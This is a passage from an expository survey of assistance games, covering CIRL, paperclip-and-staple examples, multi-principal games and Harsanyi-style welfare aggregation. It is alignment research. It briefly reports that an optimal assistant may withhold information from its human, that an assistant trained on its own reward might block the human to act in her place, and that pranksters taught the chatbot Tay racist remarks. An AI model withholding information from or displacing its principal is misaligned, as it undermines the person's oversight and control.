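# Assistance games with one human and one robot, and their extension to several humans

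## The assistance game with one human and one robot

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing what that person wants. Its two players are a human and a robot, which can be any AI system that acts on someone's behalf, with or without a body. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and the name in its title, abbreviated CIRL. Many later papers use the two names interchangeably, although Hadfield-Menell, in an interview with Filan (2021), described CIRL as the "simplest base case" of a wider class of assistance games.

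Designers of AI systems usually write down an objective for the machine to optimise, but written objectives tend to leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. The assistance game responds to this problem by not requiring anyone to write the objective down. The robot starts out uncertain about the objective and does better for the human as it learns more about it.

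An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a person's objectives by computing a reward function that would make their recorded actions optimal. It has two defects as a method for assistance. First, it recovers the reward from the person's own point of view. A robot that watched someone's morning routine and then optimised the inferred reward would, as Hadfield-Menell put it to Filan, wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a useful robot would have the coffee ready while the person washes. This defect is easy to repair by making the human's reward the robot's objective. Second, and more fundamentally, IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who wants a robot to learn has good reason to act differently.

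### The 2016 definition

A CIRL game consists of the following parts.

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one and encodes the human's preferences. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) turns a state, a pair of actions and θ into a number.
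- P₀ is the prior, the probabilities that both players assign to the starting state and to θ before they have observed anything.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The parameter θ can be a single number that sets the trade-off between two goods, or something much more complex. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task where θ is a set of test cases that the finished program should pass, and its own experiments use an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ.

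The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The transition rule then produces the next state. In some later versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in each step so that the robot can respond to her action immediately.

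A policy is a rule that specifies a player's action after any history of play. The human's policy can also depend on θ. An optimal policy pair maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding such a pair does not solve the practical problem. It shows the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but people do not agree on a code with their machines in advance.

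### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's worked example, a human wants paperclips and staples. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and s staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)s to her. She acts once and can make two items in total. The robot sees what she made, then acts once, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. It initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

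Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* give dollar values for her options. The table below adds the robot's response to each, assuming the robot takes her choice at face value.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
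| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

If the human made two staples, the robot could infer only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate of θ would then be 0.25, which gives 90 staples an expected value of $67.50, compared with $50 for 50 of each. The robot would make too many staples because it could not tell a person who barely prefers staples from one who has no use for paperclips. By making one of each instead, she gives up two cents on her own work and gains $4.10 on the robot's.

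Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ) to the human, while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The second option is better than the first when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it is better than making only paperclips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. In the optimal equilibrium, she therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these values, whereas a person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behavior correctly infers from one of each that θ is near the middle, and its best reply is to make 50 of each, so neither player could do better by changing strategy.

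Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that, in some games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not to act as an expert who maximises her immediate reward. In a simulation, they had one algorithm play the human and steer a robot around a grid. A second algorithm inferred from the route which cells were valuable, and the robot then acted on that inference. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, routes chosen to teach the robot beat expert routes on every measure. The expert route went straight to the best cell and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that cell was. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching helps in the model but doesn't test whether people teach this way.

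### Two structural results

The standard tool for planning one step at a time is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates the belief as observations arrive.

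Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a kitchen example to show how assistance games relate to POMDPs. A human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot does not know which. If she chose her ingredients by a fixed rule and ignored the robot, she would be part of its environment, and the robot would face an ordinary POMDP with her recipe as the hidden part of the state. In an assistance game, her choices depend on the robot's belief and also change it. Problems with two decision-makers who each hold private information are in general far harder than POMDPs, and general methods for them take doubly exponential time.

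The first structural result is that an assistance game avoids this difficulty. For any CIRL game there is a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states that can match the reward of any policy pair in the game. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want the sandwich and tomatoes if you want the soup", which she applies to her private knowledge of θ. This works because θ is the only private information in the game and the human receives all of it at the start. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

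The reduced problem is still large, because the coordinator has to choose among all possible rules for the human, and their number grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. In the kitchen each player has four options per step (bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing). With two recipes the coordinator picks from 4² × 4 = 64 combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the robot; with ten recipes it picks from over four million. Malik and colleagues cut the choice back to the robot's own four options by computing the human's best reply during planning, which they could do because she knows the full state. Their method also works when the human makes mistakes, provided that her choices still depend on how good each action is for her. Lazarski and Fisac still describe the remaining planning problem as intractable for a robot that has to act in real time, and they offer an exact shortcut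 only for games in which one action by the human can reveal her goal.

Even when the human and the robot share a reward, they can still do badly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the two play the game repeatedly and have to learn how to interpret each other's actions. According to the paper, this is difficult because each human action both earns reward and gives the robot information, and the action that earns the most reward may be the least informative. The paper proves that no efficient learning method can guarantee, over the long run, more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists think are distinct turn out to be the same. It also gives algorithms that reach that fraction.

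The second structural result concerns games with two phases, a learning phase in which the human demonstrates and a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. In deployment the robot's best policy is to act as though θ were equal to the mean of its belief. In the office-supplies game the expected value of p paperclips and s staples is E[θ]p + (1 − E[θ])s, so nothing about the belief matters except its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a human who makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples then has a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, and it behaves exactly as if it knew that θ was 1/6. (Where the reward is not linear in θ, the robot averages the reward functions and not θ itself.)

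A robot that is sure θ is 0.5 and a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 will both make 50 of each. Uncertainty is useful, and gives the robot a reason to hold back, only while the robot can still learn more about θ.

### What the definition settles in advance

Several hard questions never arise in this game, because the definition answers them before play starts.

- There is no question of whose reward counts. The robot's payoff is the human's reward and nothing else. Economists' models of employers and employees, which the 2016 paper discusses, have to deal with an employee who has wishes of his own; in CIRL the only gap between the two sides is what the human knows and the robot does not.
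- The human has no motive to mislead. She may well do something other than what she would do alone, as the case of θ = 0.49 shows, but with identical payoffs any departure that helps her helps the robot just as much.
- Both players start from the same prior. Lazarski and Fisac point out that this lets either of them work out what the robot believes at any moment, which is what makes teaching possible. Starting beliefs can matter a great deal. In their block-building example, the human wants one of two shapes, and a robot that reads her moves as though she were working alone may begin with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong one. In that case it builds the wrong shape whatever she does.
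- Nobody has to compare one person's gains with another's. If every reward in the game were multiplied by ten, neither player would behave any differently.
- There is no second robot, with a different principal (the person a robot acts for), to cooperate or compete with.

The definition also simplifies by holding θ fixed and assuming that the human knows it. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions while keeping a single human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a human who does not know at first which of several options is best for her and has to find out while the robot helps.

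### Several humans

In the survey of related work in their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested an extension in which the robot would try to maximise the collective utility of a group of humans whose objectives may compete. They likened this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people's choices lead to a desired result. Five years later, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the game humanity is actually playing with its AI systems is not CIRL, partly because it involves many people.

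Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, took up the suggestion. In a multi-principal assistance game (MPAG) one robot acts on behalf of N humans, who may want very different things. They had in mind systems such as recommendation engines, self-driving cars and parole algorithms, each of which affects many people at once. The case they work out in detail extends the two-phase game above. Each human i has a private reward function Rᵢ, which the robot does not know, and gives demonstrations from which the robot can learn. To turn N reward functions into one objective the designers choose a social welfare function W, a rule that converts everyone's utilities into a single score. A later workshop paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), writes down what each side is after. The robot looks for the course of action τ that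 maximises

W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)),

while human i looks for the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where τ₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's demonstrations and g is the procedure that turns all the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. With a single human, and W simply equal to her reward, the two lines have the same target. With two or more they generally do not, and the game, in the paper's words, is "no longer fully cooperative".

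The two standard choices of W are the sum of everyone's rewards and the minimum, which is the reward of the worst-off person. A footnote in the later paper gives an example in which one person values three possible actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest sum, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, and the highest minimum. If the first person cares more intensely, so that her values become 0.9, 0.1 and 0, her favourite has the highest sum, but the middle action still has the highest minimum because each of the others leaves somebody with nothing.

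In both versions of the example, all three actions are Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative would make one person better off without making the other worse off. An outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal is hard to defend, because someone could gain without anyone losing. But there are often many Pareto-optimal outcomes, and W is needed to choose among them.

An MPAG therefore drops three of the assumptions that CIRL relies on. Several rewards now count instead of one. The robot's payoff differs from each human's, so a person may gain by demonstrating preferences she does not have. People's rewards must also be comparable, at least if W is a sum, because multiplying one person's rewards by ten can now change what the robot does, though it changes nothing in the one-human game. In part of their analysis, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each person's rewards over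 the available options add up to the same total.

The other two stipulations mostly still hold. There is still only one robot. The 2020 definitions give everyone the same transition rule, so the people in the game can disagree about what they want but not about how the world works.

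## The view that the one-human case should come first

Most work on assistance games has dealt with one human, and the simplest argument for this is that the one-human case is hard enough. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) call the problem of aligning an AI system with a single person, or with "a team of humans in close agreement", "already a very difficult one", and add that approaches such as IRL and CIRL "have only begun to address it". They concede this even though the rest of their paper concerns a robot whose principals disagree.

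In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report on how technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest viewing alignment with one human as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. Critch and Krueger see little hope for arrangements with more people or more systems if people cannot make one system do what one person wants.

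One-human methods are also used in methods for groups. The first MPAG paper, by Fickinger and colleagues, describes a robot that runs IRL on each person's demonstrations separately, combines the N estimated reward functions using the social welfare function W, and then plans for the result. Better ways of inferring one person's reward function would therefore help even a researcher who cares only about groups, at least as long as people demonstrate honestly.

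Many products also have one user at a time. When a coding assistant misreads an ambiguous request, it fails one person, and a theory of voting would not help. Giving the human and the robot identical payoffs also makes the mathematics easier, because the reduction of CIRL to a single-agent planning problem depends on them. Fickinger and colleagues call the one-human setting "appealing" because the robot and the human share a goal.

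Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if its members agree closely enough, and organise themselves well enough, for an AI system to treat it as one human. They write that how to tell when an institution meets this condition is an open research question.

### One-human games from 2024 to 2026

The standard definition lets both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) keep one human and one assistant but let each see only part of the state. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever keep information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action available to the assistant, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, would have told her more.

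They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take such an action, and they identify three incentives for it:

- The assistant may know something the human does not and have no way to tell her except through what it lets her see.
- The human may choose whatever pays best immediately. Restricting what she sees can then work as a question about her preferences, because her choice reveals them. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or has a channel for telling the assistant what she wants.
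- The human may make more mistakes when she has complete information, so that she decides better with less.

Emmons and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when one judges the assistant's policy as a whole. But such a pair may require the two players to use an unnatural code. A person normally takes a thermometer reading of 37 degrees to mean that the temperature is 37 degrees, and does not treat it as a message from her assistant. The computation also gets harder, because both players now hold private information and the reduction to a single-agent POMDP no longer applies. All of these results arise with one human and no conflict of interest, so they support Critch and Russell's remark about difficulty.

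Laidlaw and colleagues worked on scaling up assistance games. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In the *AssistanceZero* game, an assistant helps build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types. Both players gain a point when either makes a correct move and lose a point when either makes an incorrect one.

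The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard method that improves behaviour by trial and error, but it did essentially none of the building. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended on the human's moves as well as the assistant's and a sensible guess about an unseen house often lost a point. The assistant therefore learned to do almost nothing. Shared payoffs simplify the theory, but here they made training harder. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, together with other adjustments, helped slightly. But the result is no longer an assistance game, and the researchers warn that such an assistant might stop the human from acting in order to act in her place.

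In their own algorithm, a neural network predicts the hidden plan and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose what the assistant does. They tested it with a simulated human that combined imitation of recorded players with planning. The simulated human needed 245 building moves on average when working alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26% of the house. A comparison assistant, which they trained to imitate an expert helper the way companies train chatbots on example answers, built about 3%.

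The researchers then ran a study with real people. After one practice build, each participant built the same house four more times, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer building moves with the new assistant than alone.

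Each game in this study involved only one participant's goal, so no two people ever wanted different houses on the same plot. The method accounts for some differences between people, because the simulated human learned from recordings of five players and can represent a mixture of skill levels. But the assistant uses those differences only to infer what sort of person it is helping.

The theoretical papers of July 2026 by Lazarski and Fisac and by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also have one human each. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods whose average shortfall from the 63% benchmark over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), or to 1/√T if the human and the assistant share a codebook from the start. Both rates assume that the human's changing preferences follow a sequence fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits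 on what the pair can learn when the preferences may react to earlier play.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-human game to assistants built on large language models. The hidden θ is what the user meant by an ambiguous request. The assistant writes several guesses about it in plain language and weights each one. It then simulates how the user would answer a clarifying question, estimates how well it could act on the answer, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

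On a benchmark of household planning tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the method often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. A language model played the user in these experiments, so the results do not establish how real people would respond. The burden of each question also always fell on the user who could benefit from it.

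### The case against waiting

Fickinger and colleagues write that AI systems in the real world "do not fit this one human, one AI paradigm". Even a product with one user at a time may have several principals. In the second MPAG paper, they discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, the users mostly wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. A model with one human would have to leave out Microsoft or most of the users.

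In a broader argument, Critch and Krueger describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems and sort cases first by the number of humans, then by the number of systems.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | Single/single, as in CIRL | Single/multi |
| **Several humans** | Multi/single, as in an MPAG | Multi/multi |

According to ARCHES, much of the technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the single/single case, which has one human and one AI system. ARCHES does not conclude that the other three cases, which have several humans, several systems or both, deserve priority. Its preface declines to rank its 29 research directions, of which 12 concern one human and one system and four concern several of each.

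They do argue that a single/single situation will not last. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will have reasons to seek a share of control over it or to copy it. Outsiders will want a say because the system matters to them. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. The creators will also have an economic reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reasons to reproduce what the system can do.

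Critch and Russell's "team of humans in close agreement" may agree only while its system is weak and the stakes are low, then split when the system begins to work. If so, the one-human model fits worst when the system has become powerful.

The thesis also complicates the claim that one-human research is a first step towards the rest. Critch and Krueger agree that a better understanding of the single/single case should improve understanding of the other three. But if a breakthrough allows companies to deploy many systems that each serve their own user well, the result is immediately a multi/multi situation, and nobody has designed the systems to cope with one another. Solutions for one human might also make competing developers more willing to deploy quickly. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that society may need solutions for several humans and several systems "in short order" after it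 has one for single/single delegation.

Whether that is a reason to start now depends on how well people can coordinate without new technical tools. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view, that institutions would manage, and a pessimistic one. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which in 1987 banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. For the pessimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms. They do not predict which view will prove right, but they make the value judgement that it is wise to work on the technical problems of many humans and many systems before the world urgently needs the answers.

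The flash crash is better evidence about many systems than about one system with many principals, because the trouble came from the way different firms' trading algorithms interacted. For an MPAG, in which a single robot serves everyone, the more relevant parts of the multiplicity thesis are its claims about outsiders who want a share of control and creators who fall out. Critch and Krueger support those claims with reasoning about incentives, not with cases. Still, even if the one-human problem is hard and important, the argument for preparing early requires only that the problem with several humans will arrive soon after the one-human problem is solved and will take a long time to work out.

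Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 CIRL paper, treats the one-human game as a base to build on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he calls a game with one human and one robot the "simplest case" and lists ways to extend it, including imperfectly rational humans, several humans and several robots. His list of open problems includes "social aggregation", or how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

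Russell names three difficulties with serving several people. Some people have evil preferences, and a robot that serves everyone must decide what weight to give them. Some preferences are relative, so that one person is satisfied only by having more than another. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He raises a further problem, that people's preferences change over time, which a robot with a single principal would face too. The useful systems he has in mind include personal digital assistants and household robots. A digital assistant may well answer to one person, but most household robots would have to answer to everyone at home.

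### The publication record

Where papers have been published might indicate how seriously researchers take the several-human problem. CIRL appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the one-human papers by Emmons and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues appeared in 2025 in the main proceedings of ICML, another leading conference. Both MPAG papers appeared in 2020 at workshops, the first at ICML and the second at NeurIPS. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, and they often take earlier-stage work. Later papers that use the name "multi-principal assistance game" are hard to find.

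These few papers are weak evidence of a preference for the one-human case. A paper on negotiable reinforcement learning, a framework for a robot whose principals hold different beliefs, appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2018, so work on several principals could be accepted there. Workshop publication may reflect the authors' choice or the stage of their work. Research on the topic has also continued under other names, for instance in work on voting rules for human feedback.

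The shortage of follow-ups may reflect technical difficulty rather than priorities. Laidlaw and colleagues describe even one-human assistance games as "poorly studied", both because planning under uncertainty about the reward seemed computationally intractable and because an assistant needs an accurate model of how people will respond to it. Adding more humans would not make either problem easier.

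The author lists also count against the idea of two rival camps. Russell co-wrote the 2017 paper on disagreeing principals, both MPAG papers, and the one-human papers by Emmons, Laidlaw and Ananthakrishnan and their colleagues. Hadfield-Menell was the lead author of the CIRL paper and co-wrote both MPAG papers. These publications don't show whether the two researchers kept returning to the one-human case because they thought it should come first, because it yielded results, or because their students and funders preferred it.

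If researchers take the one-human case first, they need to move on to several humans at some point. Nine years after CIRL, Laidlaw and colleagues still proposed, as their next step, training chat assistants through assistance games with one human and one assistant.

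## The view that the robot should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility

When a robot has several principals, its designers have to choose a social welfare function, usually a weighted sum. The robot multiplies each person's utility, a number for how much that person values an outcome, by a fixed weight and picks whatever gives the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues use the plain sum, which gives everyone the same weight, for the analysis in their second MPAG paper. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the whole approach, the technical argument for the weighted sum in AI alignment usually rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

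When Harsanyi (1955) published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, economists had largely given up on adding utilities, because critics had argued that nobody could measure or compare people's satisfactions. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form that suited one's ethical values. Harsanyi showed that, under a few modest-looking conditions, the function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

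### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four assumptions, stated here for a robot that ranks prospects on behalf of a group.

- Each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. One of the theory's axioms, independence, matters later: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better after the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both.
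- The robot's ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
- The robot respects a Pareto condition. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the robot, and if someone also finds it better, the robot ranks it higher.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

Expected utility theory lets us measure utility with gambles. We can assign Ann's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7.

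*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two people using little more than a coin toss. Suppose Ann might get some good a and Ben some good b. Let U be the robot's utility, with U = 0 when both people get their worst outcomes.

1. Compare two gambles. In the first, heads gives both people their goods and tails gives both their worst outcomes. In the second, heads gives only Ann her good and tails gives only Ben his. Either way, each person has a one-half chance of getting their own good, so neither prefers one gamble to the other.
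2. By the Pareto condition, the robot must be indifferent too. Its expected utility is ½U(a, b) for the first gamble and ½U(a, worst) + ½U(worst, b) for the second, so U(a, b) = U(a, worst) + U(worst, b).
3. Ann is indifferent between a and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability u_A(a), her utility for a. If Ben gets his worst outcome in both cases, the robot must be indifferent as well. So U(a, worst) = w_A × u_A(a), where w_A is the robot's utility when Ann has her best outcome and Ben his worst. The same reasoning gives U(worst, b) = w_B × u_B(b).
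4. Therefore U(a, b) = w_A u_A(a) + w_B u_B(b).

The first step works only if both people think the coin is fair. If Ben thought heads more likely, he would prefer the first gamble, and the argument would fail. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a robot with fixed weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies when its principals hold different beliefs.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on this assumption from 1955 but made it explicit only in 1992. The assumption fails for a robot that makes a single stock of office supplies for two people to share. Other proofs do not need it, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking.

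Critch and Russell derive a version for a robot that acts over many steps. If two principals share beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are weights for which each of its choices maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the Pareto condition is violated only slightly, the combined utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

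A robot that plans ahead faces another complication if its principals discount the future differently. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.99 per step and Ben's is 0.9. With equal weights at the start, a reward to Ann 50 steps later counts over 100 times as much as the same reward to Ben. A reward function that depends only on the current state cannot represent this shift. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that combining such preferences consistently requires rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

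The theorem does not determine the weights. In the proof, w_A is the robot's own evaluation of a world where Ann has everything she wants and Ben nothing, and any positive number satisfies the assumptions. A robot can give Ann 99% of the weight and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. His 1955 version allowed even negative weights, because it used a weaker Pareto condition that required only that the robot be indifferent whenever everyone else was.

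Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes, and who chooses by expected utility. Because the chances are equal, the observer would give everyone's utility the same weight. John Rawls later put people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" but argued that they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gets equal weights by adding another condition to Harsanyi's. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities are on a common scale.

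### Ann, Ben and the office supplies

In this example, the robot from the paperclips-and-staples game has two principals, Ann and Ben, who have both reported θ honestly. Ann has θ = 0.9, so she cares mostly about paperclips. Ben has θ = 0.4, so he slightly prefers staples. The last three columns of the table repeat the calculation with Ben's utilities multiplied by three.

| The robot makes | Ann | Ben | Sum | Lower of the two | Ben × 3 | New sum | New lower |
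|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 36 | 117 | 36 | 108 | 189 | 81 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 162 | 171 | 9 |

On the original numbers, a robot that maximises the sum makes 90 paperclips. A robot that follows the max-min rule, which maximises the lower of the two utilities, makes 50 of each, because 90 paperclips would leave Ben with only 36. If Ben's numbers are tripled, the first robot makes 50 of each. The second makes 90 paperclips, because Ben no longer appears to be worse off. Yet tripling changes only the unit, which expected utility theory leaves arbitrary, and Ben ranks the three options, and any gamble over them, exactly as before. Ben could therefore gain by exaggerating.

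Multiplying Ben's utilities by three has the same effect as giving him three times Ann's weight, so the example also shows that the robot's choice depends on the weights. If the weights sum to 1, the robot acts as if it served a single person whose θ was the weighted average of Ann's 0.9 and Ben's 0.4. With equal weights this average is 0.65. The robot makes 90 paperclips if Ann's weight is above 14/45 (about 31%), 90 staples if it is below 4/45 (about 9%), and 50 of each in between. All three choices are therefore consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

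### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Critics have long objected that there is no fact about whether Ann's gain of 31 from one option is bigger than Ben's loss of 14. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi replied with an analogy to probability. Someone who chooses rationally under uncertainty must act as if she assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even without the evidence to justify the numbers. Likewise, anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must act as if she compared people's utilities. This is a good answer to a designer who hopes to avoid comparisons, because a robot that makes 90 paperclips has in effect made one, but it does not help the designer decide which comparison is right.

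One response is to put everyone on a standard scale, as Fickinger and colleagues do by making each person's utilities over the available options add up to 1. Someone who cares about only one option then has a utility of 1 for it, while someone who cares equally about three has a utility of 1/3 for each. Ann's and Ben's utilities each add up to 140, so the robot still makes 90 paperclips after both sets are divided by 140.

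Another common scale assigns 1 to each person's best option and 0 to their worst. Ann's utilities become 1 for 90 paperclips, 0.57 for 50 of each and 0 for 90 staples, while Ben's become 0, 0.78 and 1. The sums are 1, 1.35 and 1, so the robot makes 50 of each. Both scales represent the same preferences and look fair, but they lead to different choices.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out another defect of the second scale in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of resources. An option that nobody wants can change the choice between two others. If the robot could also make nothing, which is worth 0 to both people, Ann's scale would run from 0 to 81 and Ben's from 0 to 54. The sum for 90 paperclips would rise to 1.67 and the sum for 50 of each to 1.54, so the robot would switch back to paperclips because of an option it would never take. Fixing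 each person's total at 1 causes a milder form of the same problem. Adding an option to make 50 staples would raise Ben's unscaled total more than Ann's, which would shrink his other utilities relative to hers.

Both scales also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the robot is allocating medicine and one person needs it to live while another wants it for a mild headache, scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 hides the difference. Fickinger and colleagues need some such assumption because their robot sees only which options people choose, and choices alone do not show how much one person cares compared with another.

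Hall and colleagues base the rule on the comparisons that a designer can justify. They require the rule to satisfy a Pareto condition, be unaffected by irrelevant options and not jump when utilities change slightly. The table states their results in terms of utility and applies them to Ann and Ben, treating the two equally.

| What the designer can compare across people | Resulting rule | What the robot makes |
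|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Max-min, if the designer also favours transfers to the worse-off | 50 of each |
| The size of gains and losses | Sum | 90 paperclips |
| Both of these | Average utility with an optional penalty for inequality | 90 paperclips, or 50 of each if the penalty is large |
| Neither, but there is a benchmark that is worse for everyone | Product of each person's gain over the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark |

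The rule in the last row is the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling a person's utility multiplies every product of gains by the same amount, so it cannot alter the choice. If the benchmark is that the robot makes nothing, 90 paperclips give 81 × 36 = 2,916 and 50 of each give 2,500, so the robot makes paperclips. But suppose an older machine would otherwise have made 50 staples, worth 5 to Ann and 30 to Ben. The products are then 76 × 6 = 456 and 45 × 20 = 900, so the robot makes 50 of each. The rule therefore avoids the problem of units, but its choice depends on the benchmark. Without a benchmark or any comparisons between people, the only rules that meet all the conditions let one person decide everything, a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

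Hall and colleagues illustrate the choice between sum and product with owners of solar panels whose output a grid operator sometimes has to cut. If the panels and tariffs are identical, a lost kilowatt-hour costs every owner the same, and maximising the sum is reasonable. If the cuts hurt some owners more than others, and only the owners know how much, maximising the product is safer. A robot in a home or office rarely deals with anything as measurable as a kilowatt-hour, so the case for a plain sum is weaker there.

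### Whether the sum is utilitarian

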